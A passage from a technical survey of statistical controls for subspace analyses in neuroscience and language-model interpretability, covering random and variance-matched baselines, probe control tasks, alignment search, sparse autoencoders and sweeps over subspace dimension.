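Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, applied the method to a brain region involved in navigation and memory. They recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to steer an avatar around a screen and catch fleeing prey. In some sessions a predator chased the avatar. The team divided the screen into 36 squares and calculated each neuron's average firing rate for every position of the avatar ("self"), of the prey the patient went on to catch, of any other prey, and of the predator. The data from four of the patients also included maps of where they were looking.

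For each pair of maps, Chericoni and colleagues estimated the covariance of the combined activity and drew 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces from it as a baseline. The alignment index was 0.15 for self and the chosen prey, 0.12 for self and the unchosen prey, 0.17 for self and the predator, and 0.24 for self and gaze. All four were below the baseline (p < 0.001). The maps still had something in common, since a classifier trained to tell left from right using the self maps' activity was 73% accurate on activity for the chosen prey.

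Noise could account for part of the separation. Each set of maps contains only 36 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If both sets were pure noise, the top ten components of one would capture almost none of the other's variance, while a subspace drawn from the combined covariance would capture some of both. The index would then fall below the baseline even with no structure to separate.

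A further check by the same team shows that this is a real concern for the chosen prey. They split the trials in half 500 times and compared the covariance of the self maps between halves. The self maps matched each other better than they matched the chosen-prey maps in only 48% of the splits, though the self–prey comparison used the same trials for both maps, which may have inflated that match. For the unchosen prey, the self maps matched each other better in essentially every split, so the evidence for separate subspaces is stronger there.

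Some papers account for noise in the comparison. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* notes that two samples from the same subspace can have an index below 1 because of noise or too little data, and it calculates a chance level from subsets of data recorded in the same condition. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* fits the reference components to one part of the data and measures variance in another. Fitted noise then no longer inflates the denominator of the index, and the index can exceed 1.

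### Random datasets with the same covariances

Some claims are about how activity changes over time, and a random subspace has no time course to compare. For example, activity in motor cortex seems to rotate during a reach, tracing loops in certain planes, but any smooth set of signals might produce such loops if a researcher searched enough planes. In 2017 Elsayed and Cunningham introduced the tensor maximum entropy method, which controls for this by generating whole artificial datasets, called surrogates.

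Li's *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* explains that the method takes three simpler features of the data as given: how individual neurons respond to the experimental conditions, how firing rates correlate over time, and how neurons correlate with one another. It then tests whether the pattern of interest goes beyond what those features would produce.

The data form a three-way table (a tensor) with an entry for each time, neuron and condition. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* subtracts a mean tensor, so that the remaining entries Z sum to zero along each axis, and then computes one covariance matrix for each axis. In the matrix for time, the entry for times i and j is the sum of Z(i, k, c) × Z(j, k, c) over all neurons k and conditions c. Of the probability distributions P over tables of this size whose expected means and covariances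 equal those of the data, the method uses the one with the greatest entropy, −∫P log P. Maximising entropy spreads the probability as widely as those constraints allow, so surrogates drawn from this distribution have no other structure built in.

The normal distribution has the greatest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance matrix, so drawing a covariance-sampled direction is the simplest case of the same idea. When the data have three axes, researchers can choose how many of their covariances to preserve. In the auditory study, one type of surrogate preserves only the covariance over time, a second adds the covariance across neural dimensions, and a third adds the covariance across stimuli to those two.

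Researchers then run the same analysis on the real data and on each surrogate. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* used this method to test whether rotations in recordings from people speaking were surprising, given how smoothly the activity varied. If the surrogates had rotated as strongly, the simpler features would have been enough to explain the rotations, though the rotations could still have been present in the brain.

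A failure to beat the surrogates can also result from having too few signals. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared neural activity with recordings of muscles and limb motion, which supplied far fewer signals. Rotations in the neural activity were significant against the surrogates, but not after the number of neurons was cut to match. The paper instead compared muscles and limb motion with equally small random groups of neurons.

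### Which control for which measurement

Covariance sampling does not match the variance of any particular target. In the toy space, it gives subspaces that carry about 64% of the variance, whether the target carries 20% or 90%. Two other controls match the target in ways that suit different measurements. A variance-matched control carries the same share of the variance as the target, and a norm-matched control changes the activation by the same length as the target does.

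Measuring overlap does not involve intervening on the network, so there is no change whose length could be matched. The researcher needs to know how often two subspaces would align if both came from the active part of the space, and can estimate this from covariance-sampled subspaces. An unweighted baseline is still useful for testing whether subspaces are related at all. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, for example, tests whether two subspaces are closer than chance by comparing their principal angles with those of 1,000 random subspaces of the same dimension.

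For ablation, a variance-matched control is more informative, because removing that much activity might do harm whichever subspace it came from. Drawing unweighted subspaces until one matches is impractical, since in the toy space a share of 45.6% is more than 30 standard deviations above the average. A researcher can instead pick random sets of principal components whose variances add up to the right total. Another option is to replace Σ^½ in the sampling procedure with Σ^(a/2) and adjust a. Setting a to 0 gives unweighted draws, and setting it to 1 gives covariance sampling. In the toy space, a value between 0.6 and 0.7 gives an average share of about 45%. If the activations have a nonzero mean, the researcher should match the mean squared length of the removed part rather than its variance, because ablation also removes part of the mean.

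Scaling up the ablation of a low-variance subspace to match the norm of a larger ablation can mean that it no longer removes the component. In the toy space, ablating the ten strong coordinates produces a change three times as long as ablating ten random dimensions. To match the lengths, the researcher would have to subtract the random component three times, which would leave it pointing the opposite way at twice its original length. Norm matching can still make sense when the object to remove is not a linear subspace, as in experiments on the "J-space" of language models.

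Norm matching is the natural choice for added vectors because the researcher sets their length directly. But a length that is ordinary along a high-variance direction can be extreme along a low-variance one. Random vectors drawn from a distribution with the activations' covariance, then scaled to the added vector's length, would match that length exactly and roughly match how unusual the change is.

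### Principal components as a rival

A simpler test compares the target with the top principal components, which carry more variance than any other subspace of the same dimension. They set an upper limit on the target's variance rather than matching it. If removing the target does more damage than removing these components, the amount of variance removed cannot explain the difference.

*Beyond Accuracy* (November 2026) uses this control to test subspaces meant to capture the language of a text. The study gave four language models the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and built ten-dimensional language subspaces in two ways. One method used the differences between the languages' average activations. The other subtracted each problem's average activation across its translations and found the main directions in what was left. The control subspace came from principal components of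 all the activations, scaled to equal length, and used no language labels.

The researchers first measured how much of the change in an activation between two translations lay in each subspace, using problems from a separate collection and the layer where the first method captured the least. In R1-Distill, the language averages captured 24.0% of the change, the translation method 29.6% and the unlabelled components 26.5%. In GLM-Z1 the figures were 32.8%, 39.5% and 34.6%. The translation method captured more than the unlabelled components in all four models, but by much less than a comparison with random subspaces would suggest. In a similar test on another model, ten random dimensions captured 0.28%.

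They then ablated each subspace and retested the language classifier, whose accuracy had been 100% in every model.

| Model | Language averages removed | Translation subspace removed | Principal components removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

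In Qwen3 and GLM-Z1, the unlabelled components did more damage than either language subspace. In Qwen2.5, they did about as much damage as the language averages. R1-Distill was the only model where both language subspaces did more damage than the unlabelled components, and the effect there was small.

The study also edited the language subspaces of Qwen2.5 while the model processed a problem, to try to improve its answers. The researchers varied the strength of the edits, measured by how much they changed the activations, which is a form of norm matching. The best of 37 settings raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 62.6% to 64.2%. None of the settings edited a random subspace or the unlabelled principal components, so it is unclear whether the gain had anything to do with language.

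### When the control contains the target

The main objection to high-variance controls is that they may contain part of the target and hide a real effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, for example, all the activations came from problems in eleven languages, so language was probably one of the main sources of variance. The unlabelled components captured about as much of the change between translations as the language subspaces did, which suggests that they contained many of the same directions. Removing them may therefore have damaged the classifier because it removed language information, not because removing any high-variance directions would have the same effect.

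Training may also give more variance to the features a network relies on. High variance would then be part of what makes those features important, and a control that matches the target's variance would remove some of the effect under test. Ecologists have met a similar problem with random communities that were meant to exclude the effects of competition but already contained them.

In the toy space, let the target again be five strong and five weak coordinates, and suppose the network's behaviour depends only on the target's five strong coordinates. A variance-matched control could use five of the space's ten strong coordinates, chosen at random, and five weak ones. On average, it would include half of the target's strong coordinates. If each of these contributes equally to the behaviour, the control would do half as much damage as the target on average, even though no coordinate outside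 the target affects the behaviour.

One remedy is to compare controls that overlap the target by different amounts. Every control in this example carries 45.6% of the variance, but may contain none, some or all of the target's five strong coordinates. If variance alone explains the damage, all the controls should do about the same damage, whereas if the target matters, the damage should rise with the number of its strong coordinates in the control. The cleanest comparison uses the other five strong coordinates, which carry the same variance without overlapping the target.

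That comparison is possible only if there is enough activity outside the target. When the target is all ten strong coordinates, the rest of the toy space holds 10% of the variance, spread over 90 dimensions, so ten of those dimensions carry only 1.1%. A control that carries close to the target's 90% must consist almost entirely of the target's own directions. Ablation then cannot separate the importance of what those directions encode from the effect of removing so much activity.

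## Matching the procedure that found the subspace

Researchers usually find the subspace they want to test by training a probe, computing principal components, or adjusting a set of directions until removing them greatly harms the network's performance. A random subspace doesn't come from a search like this, even if it carries the same variance as the target, so a difference between the two could come from the search rather than the network.

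A search for a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space has k(d − k) free parameters. A basis for the subspace is a d × k matrix, which has dk entries, but multiplying it by any invertible k × k matrix gives another basis for the same subspace, so k² of those degrees of freedom are redundant. This comes to 900 free parameters for a ten-dimensional subspace of the toy space, and 20,464 for a four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

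A search over many subspaces can find one that accounts for a large share of the variance even in pure noise. Suppose we record 100 activations in a 100-dimensional space where every coordinate is independent noise with variance 1. A random ten-dimensional subspace accounts for 10% of the variance in these activations on average, but their top ten principal components account for about 31%, because they are chosen to follow the directions that happened to vary most. The right comparison is with the top ten components fitted to another 100 noise vectors, which would also account for about 31% of the variance in those vectors.

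Testing on new recordings would reveal this mistake, since the share would fall back to 10%, but held-out data isn't enough to detect every mistake. A probe may succeed on new examples because the property is easy to read from any network that represents different words differently, even an untrained one. A subspace selected because intervening on it damages performance may also have that effect on new inputs, whatever it encodes. A procedure-matched control addresses these cases by running the same search where the claimed structure is absent.

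### Probes trained on arbitrary labels

An early control of this kind came from research on grammar. A probe that labels words by part of speech may have found grammatical information in the activations, or it may have memorised each word's label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

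Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a control task:

1. Assign each distinct word a part-of-speech tag at random, and keep that tag for every occurrence of the word.
2. Relabel the text with these tags.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

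If a probe trained on the real tags scored 97% and one trained on the random tags scored 92%, the selectivity would be five percentage points. Both probes have the same number of parameters, so the control shows how accurate a probe of that size can get when the labels have nothing to do with grammar.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang applied the method to ELMo, an early language model, and found that popular probes were not selective. Linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second but much less selective, which left it unclear which layer represents parts of speech better. Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one.

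Random labels can be too easy or too hard to learn to make a fair control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a single fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language and may make the task trivial. A probe could memorise the training words and guess the most common tag for any others. If 8% of the test words were new and the most common tag covered a quarter of the text, that probe's accuracy would be 1 − 0.08 × 0.75, or 94%.

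A linear probe may have the opposite problem. By the rule from Cover's theorem, a linear boundary in 1,000 dimensions can separate about 2,000 words with random two-way labels, far fewer than most vocabularies contain. Real labels are easier to fit if words with the same tag have similar activations. High selectivity then shows that the real labels follow some regularity in the activations, which may not be grammar. To test for grammar in particular, a researcher could use control labels that follow another regularity, such as word frequency.

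Accuracy on random labels also depends on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods. The control score therefore depends both on how much the probe can memorise and on how easy the activations make memorising.

### Removing what a probe finds

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested for use by removing the information. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until a linear classifier could no longer recover the property, then measured how much worse the model's predictions became. As a control, they removed the same number of random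 directions.

That control matches the number of dimensions removed but not the procedure, because the random directions did not come from a classifier. A closer match would be to run the same loop on control-task labels and remove the directions it finds.

### Searching for a subspace that changes behaviour

Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, looks for a subspace that controls the network's behaviour. It works on pairs of prompts that differ in one variable, such as which of two names comes first:

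1. Run the network on both prompts and record their activations, h₁ and h₂.
2. Replace the part of h₂ inside a candidate subspace with the corresponding part of h₁. If the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for the subspace, the new activation is h₂ + QQᵀ(h₁ − h₂).
3. Run the rest of the network and check whether the output is what it would be if the second prompt had the first prompt's value of the variable.
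4. Adjust Q by gradient descent to make this happen more reliably, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

The search favors any subspace that changes the output in the intended way, even one the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but no later part of the network uses it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is dormant, meaning it barely varies between prompts.

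Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for the first prompt and (−1, 0) for the second, and the search returns the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto that direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the swap adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the second activation, giving (0, 1). The dormant coordinate goes from 0 to 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the output changes. Swapping either coordinate alone would not change the output.

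Makelov, Lange and Nanda found this pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. Each prompt named two people and began to describe one of them giving something away, and the model had to name the other as the recipient. They searched for one direction that carries the order of the names. A conference version with Geiger as a co-author (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) reports how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value of 0% means no change, and values above 100% mean the model tended to prefer the other name.

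| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping one direction in the feed-forward block's hidden layer had a large effect, although swapping the whole hidden activation had almost none. Removing the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero also eliminated most of the effect. This layer usually has four times as many dimensions as the residual stream it writes to, so the directions that cannot affect the block's output span at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions.

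In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects, which is good evidence that the learned direction there carries the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because information cannot bypass it.

A random direction in the feed-forward block would probably have had very little effect, so a dimension-matched control would have made the misleading result look stronger. The team also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and reran the search, which found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding an effective direction in the original block was therefore not evidence that training had stored the order of the names there.

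### The same analysis on an untrained network

Researchers can also randomise the whole network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* to test sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a dictionary of directions. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its corresponding direction and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Each entry in the list, together with its direction, is called a latent.

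Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of them. One version used the weights from before training. Another replaced every weight with random noise that matched the mean and variance of its trained weight matrix. A third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a stricter control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so no token had a consistent vector.

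To score a latent, a language model read passages that strongly activated the latent and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge which highlighted words in other passages activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while those for the noise inputs were close to chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained versions.

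Descriptions of latents from random networks can be accurate because a random network still gives the same token similar activations each time, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. A good score for a description therefore shows that the latent responds to something recognisable, but not that the network learned it.

Heap and colleagues found that another measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate trained networks from random ones. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, as it would if latents there responded to more abstract features, while in random networks latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues also discuss earlier work on chess-playing transformers and one-layer language models, where the usual scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones.

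### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Using a random network as the control removes everything the network learned in training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the trained network and restricted the search. Its main autoencoders had 73,728 directions in the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Each direction takes 2,303 numbers to specify, so training the decoder alone means setting about 170 million numbers.

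The team compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted kinds. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder learned. In the second, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, which largely fixed the inputs that activate each latent, while the decoder learned. These are the results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12:

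| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Accuracy of a one-latent probe | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary states that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieved both baseline scores. Across all the settings tested, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The results still show that much of a good score can come from something other than learned directions. A probe uses the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and some latents will correlate with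 the concept by chance.

The editing test measures whether an edit changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and leaves other facts the same. The score averages success at the two, so the baseline is 0.5, the score for an edit that does nothing. At layer 19, full training scored 0.512 and the restricted versions scored between 0.491 and 0.509. The similarity of these scores is weak evidence about the autoencoders, because none of them did much better than the baseline.

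The directions that stayed near their starting points are also not purely random, because training could still change them substantially. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. If training pointed that component at a real feature, the vector would have a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The restriction still prevents close alignment with most features. When the minimum cosine was raised to 0.95, explained variance fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681.

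Korznikov and colleagues also found that autoencoders can reconstruct data well without recovering most of its features. They tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

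### Counting days between dates

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) compared two searches in the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The model correctly answered 42% of questions such as how many days separate 15 March and 22 June. One search trained a probe to read the day of the year, as a position on a circle, from activations near the start of the network. The probe explained 98% of the variation. The other looked for four directions whose removal would most damage the model's answers. The team calls this distributed alignment search, although it removes the contents of the subspace instead of swapping them between prompts.

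Ablating the probe's four-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Ablating the four-dimensional subspace found by searching for damage lowered accuracy from 42% to 0% on questions not used in the search. The average drop for 25 random subspaces was 0.04 points.

The probe result is by itself convincing evidence that the model does not need those directions to answer. The probe's accuracy is also less impressive given that the same kind of probe explained 95.6% of the variation on Pythia 1.4B before any training. The prompt contains the name of the month, and a probe that identified only the month and always guessed the middle of it would explain about 98%.

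The damage-seeking result is harder to interpret. Fadnavis and colleagues report that this subspace did 1,050 times as much damage as a random one, but that ratio compares a subspace selected for the damage it does with the average of unselected random subspaces. The same search also found damaging subspaces for both other tasks they report, cutting accuracy from 100% to 32% on single-digit addition and from 20% to 0% on movements along a number line. Finding a damaging subspace is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a special mechanism for dates.

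A better comparison is between subspaces that the search found for different tasks. Removing the date subspace had no effect on 80 addition questions, although the search could find a subspace whose removal badly damaged addition. Removing the date subspace also left counting intact, but it lowered accuracy on a subtraction task from 37.5% to 27.5%. The date subspace is therefore fairly specific to date questions, and this comparison is stronger evidence of that than the ratio of 1,050.

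Variance probably explains some of the damage from removing the date subspace, but not all of it. The date subspace accounted for about 19% of an activation's length, compared with 4% for a random subspace and 3% for the probe's. Because the random and probe ablations were so much smaller, their slight effect on accuracy doesn't rule out a general disturbance, although Fadnavis and colleagues argue that it does. The top four principal components are a harder test because they have high variance. Removing them lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, and removing the date subspace lowered it by about twice as much.

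The search did not always find the same subspace. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, removing four learned dimensions lowered performance by 44 points, and removing twelve lowered it by 35. If the twelve had contained the four, some of the angles between the two subspaces would have been zero, with a cosine of 1, but no cosine exceeded 0.95. At least in that model, removing different subspaces can lower performance by similar amounts, which weakens the case that the search had found the only place where the model computes durations.

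### Differences that remain

A random network can be a poor match for a trained one because weights usually change in size during training, and activations change with them. Heap and colleagues therefore kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix when randomizing it, and on several measures their randomized network was closer to the trained model than the untrained network with its original starting weights. But matching the mean and variance does not preserve the patterns within each matrix, so the variance of the activations may be spread over many more directions than in the trained network. An untrained network also cannot serve as a control for damage to a skill, because it does not have the skill.

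Even within one network, the same procedure can produce subspaces with very different variances. Suppose a researcher fits a linear regression to random labels in the toy space, using many samples. The errors in the fitted weights have a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the activations' covariance, so they are largest where the activations vary least. With random labels, the weights consist entirely of these errors. The expected squared weight is 81 times as large on each weak coordinate as on each strong one. The variance along the fitted direction is therefore about 0.12, whereas it averages 1 along a random direction and is 9 along a strong coordinate.

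If the probe for the real labels pointed along a strong coordinate, ablating its direction would remove more than 70 times as much variance as ablating this control. The control would then be easier to beat than a random direction, even though it came from exactly the same procedure. Penalising large weights reduces the problem because it discourages the probe from relying on weak coordinates. One can also fit probes to many sets of random labels and keep those whose directions carry about as much variance as the target.

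Korznikov and colleagues combined the two kinds of matching in their frozen decoders. When they drew the fixed directions from the covariance of the activations instead of uniformly, explained variance rose from 0.430 to 0.570 and probe accuracy from 0.669 to 0.692, while the editing score hardly changed. Part of the gap between random and learned directions therefore came from the directions in which activations vary most, which any search can pick up without finding individual features.

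## Comparing across a range of sizes

All of these controls test a single k. The choice of k can determine the result, but often nothing in the network fixes its value. Researchers may copy a value from earlier work or keep enough principal components to reach a round percentage of the variance.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations several times from different random starting points. They counted a feature (a learned direction) as shared if its cosine with a direction from another run was at least 0.7, and ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 46.6% of all features were shared, compared with 5.5% of the top 50 and 60.1% of the top 300. Looking only at the top 50 would suggest that important features are unusually unstable, while looking only at the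 top 300 would suggest the opposite. Delisle and Tan plotted every size from ten features to the whole dictionary, which shows that the instability is confined to the very top of the ranking.

Overlap can change even more abruptly. Suppose activity in one task varies most along the first coordinate and next most along the second, while in another task the order is reversed. The overlap between the two tasks' top k principal components is 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2.

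Instead of fixing k, researchers can report the whole curve of scores across values of k. They can also correct each score for its own chance level, which is useful when the objects have different sizes that cannot be equalised.

### The toy space at every size

The table compares the variance captured by the best k-dimensional subspace of the toy space with the average for random subspaces of the same dimension. The last column applies the correction (score − chance)/(1 − chance).

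| k | Best subspace | Random subspace | Gap, in points | Ratio | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 8 | 9 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 45% | 5% | 40 | 9 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 80 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 94.4% | 50% | 44.4 | 1.9 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 | – |

Up to k = 10, each new dimension adds nine points to the best subspace and one to the random one. After that, only weak coordinates remain, so each new dimension adds a ninth of a point to the best subspace and still adds one point to the random one. The gap is therefore largest at k = 10 and falls to zero at k = 100, where both subspaces are the whole space.

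The ratio and the corrected score also change course at k = 10. The ratio is flat and then falls, while the corrected score rises and then stays flat. The ratio is the same at k = 1 and k = 10, so reporting it alone would hide the fact that the gap is ten times as large at k = 10. Real activations rarely have such a sharp boundary between strong and weak directions, so their curves bend more gradually.

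### Why a motor-cortex study used 15 dimensions

In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (2025), Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues had to choose k for two very different populations, motor cortex neurons and motor units. Two macaques pushed on a fixed handle to steer an icon along a scrolling path of dots. The team recorded 1,257 cortical neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other, along with 134 motor units, each a spinal neuron and the muscle fibres it drives. Capturing 90% of the variance took more than 75 principal components for the cortex but only four for the motor units.

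The team used the alignment index to test whether different patterns of force use different dimensions of cortical activity. The index is uninformative at both ends of the range of k. When k equals the number of neurons, it is 1 for any pair of conditions. At k = 1, it can be close to 0 because the leading components differ, even if the conditions share all their other dimensions. The chance level also rises between these extremes. In the toy space, a random subspace has an average index of 0.11 for any k up to 10, but 0.53 at k = 50.

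Amematsro and colleagues expected low alignment in motor cortex, so they used k = 15, which made low alignment harder to find. The rival view is that motor cortex reuses one small set of dimensions, usually estimated at 10 to 12. If so, the top 15 components from any condition should cover nearly all of that set, and the index should be close to 1. The index averaged 0.41 in one monkey and 0.51 in the other. For the motor units, they expected high alignment and used k = 5 to avoid inflating it. The average there was 0.85.

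These two values of k make the comparison between cortex and motor units unequal, so the team repeated it with k set to 3% of each population (about 30 for the cortex and 3 for the motor units). The results were nearly identical. They also cut the cortical population to the size of the motor-unit population and used k = 3 for both. Cortical alignment was still far lower, so neither k nor the number of neurons explains the difference.

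Noise lowers the index. To correct for this, they split each condition's trials in half, measured the alignment between the two halves, and divided the index by that value.

### A sweep over concept dimensions

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, tested whether language models represent a piece of reasoning in the same way when it appears as prose, code or mathematics. They wrote three examples of each of 18 reasoning concepts, such as set intersection, in each of six forms, making 324 texts in all. To find a concept subspace, they averaged the activations for each concept across its texts, then took the top ten principal components of the 18 averages. For a control, they averaged by form instead. Six averages span at most five dimensions once their mean is subtracted, so the control subspace could not have ten.

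The concept score is a rank correlation that measures how well the distances between activations separate pairs of texts with the same concept from pairs with different concepts. In GPT-2 XL, the score was 0.100 in the full activation space, 0.317 in the concept subspace and −0.003 in the control. But the concept subspace had twice as many dimensions as the control, which might have raised its score.

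Yuan and Su's sweep rules this out. In GPT-2 XL, the score was 0.196 at k = 1, 0.291 at k = 5, 0.317 at k = 10 and 0.323 at k = 17, the largest size possible with 18 averages. Both a single concept dimension and a five-dimensional concept subspace therefore scored far above the five-dimensional control. The other four models showed the same pattern.

The sweep does not show how much of the score comes from the fitting. Yuan and Su chose the directions to separate a set of concepts, then scored the directions on those same concepts, and they give no curve for subspaces fitted to shuffled concept labels. They also tested concepts left out of the fitting, but those scores aren't comparable with the scores for the fitted concepts. In GPT-2 XL, the score was 0.39 on three held-out concepts and 0.317 on the concepts used in the fitting. About a third of the pairs share a concept when there are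 three concepts, compared with 5% when there are 18, and the same separation gives a higher correlation when the numbers of sharing and non-sharing pairs are closer to equal. A fair baseline for the held-out score would be the full-space score on the same three concepts.

The curve levels off after about k = 8, and Yuan and Su conclude that the relevant structure has roughly five to ten dimensions. That may be true only of these 18 concepts, and a larger set might need more principal components. Later components also tend to add less to any such curve.

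The intervention experiments did not vary k, the number of dimensions in the subspace. One experiment replaced part of a text's activation with the corresponding part from another form of the same concept, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. In GPT-2 XL, 90% stayed the same after a swap of the concept subspace, 65% after a swap of the top ten principal components of all the activations, and 47% after a swap of the whole activation. Swapping ten random dimensions left about 99% the same across the models, because it barely changed the activation. For any type of subspace in GPT-2 XL, the overlap must be 100% at k = 0 and 47% at k = 1,600, the full width of the activation. The results at k = 10 therefore partly reflect how much of the activation each swap replaced, and the top principal components carry the most variance.

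Another experiment compared ablating the ten concept dimensions with ablating the five form dimensions. Removing the form dimensions changed the predictions more in all five models. The number of dimensions can't explain that result, because the form subspace is smaller, but the variance it carried might.

### Correcting overlap when ranks differ

Delisle and Tan could not easily give their subspaces equal ranks. In the middle layers of the models they studied, the first principal component accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Autoencoders can reconstruct that component from many different combinations of features, and separate runs produce different combinations. Delisle and Tan asked whether these features at least span the same subspace in every run. For each model, they selected the features most aligned with the first component, using a cutoff of five times the median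 alignment. The number of features selected ranged from 114 to 935.

The table shows how much the subspace from one run overlaps with the subspaces from four other runs. The last column gives the figures after the same correction as before.

| Model | Rank in first run | Overlap | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 486 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.19 |
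| GPT-2 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 713 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 585 | 0.548 | 0.272 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |

GPT-2's raw overlap is two and a half times that of Pythia-6.9B, but most of it is due to chance because GPT-2's subspace fills more than half of a 768-dimensional space. After correction, GPT-2 scores about 0.22 and Pythia-6.9B about 0.25. The three models with the highest raw overlaps have the three lowest corrected scores.

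The difference between 0.22 and 0.25 is too small to show that Pythia-6.9B's subspace is more reproducible than GPT-2's, but it does show that GPT-2's higher raw score is no reason to think the opposite. Dividing the raw scores by chance would exaggerate the difference in Pythia-6.9B's favor, giving 1.2 for GPT-2 and 9.4 for Pythia-6.9B.

The correction removes only the overlap expected between uniformly random subspaces. Every run learned its features from the same activations, so even unrelated groups of features might concentrate in the same high-variance directions. Comparing random groups of features of the same size would give a stricter chance level. The ranks also depend on the cutoff, and a sweep over cutoffs would show whether the corrected scores also depend on it.

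*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) addresses a similar question by varying the subspace size r. For each r, it takes the r strongest directions among one run's features and measures how much of the variance in another run's features they capture. It finds that they capture nearly as much as the other run's own r strongest directions. Both amounts reach 100% when r is large enough, so the agreement is informative only at small r.

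### Bias in centered kernel alignment

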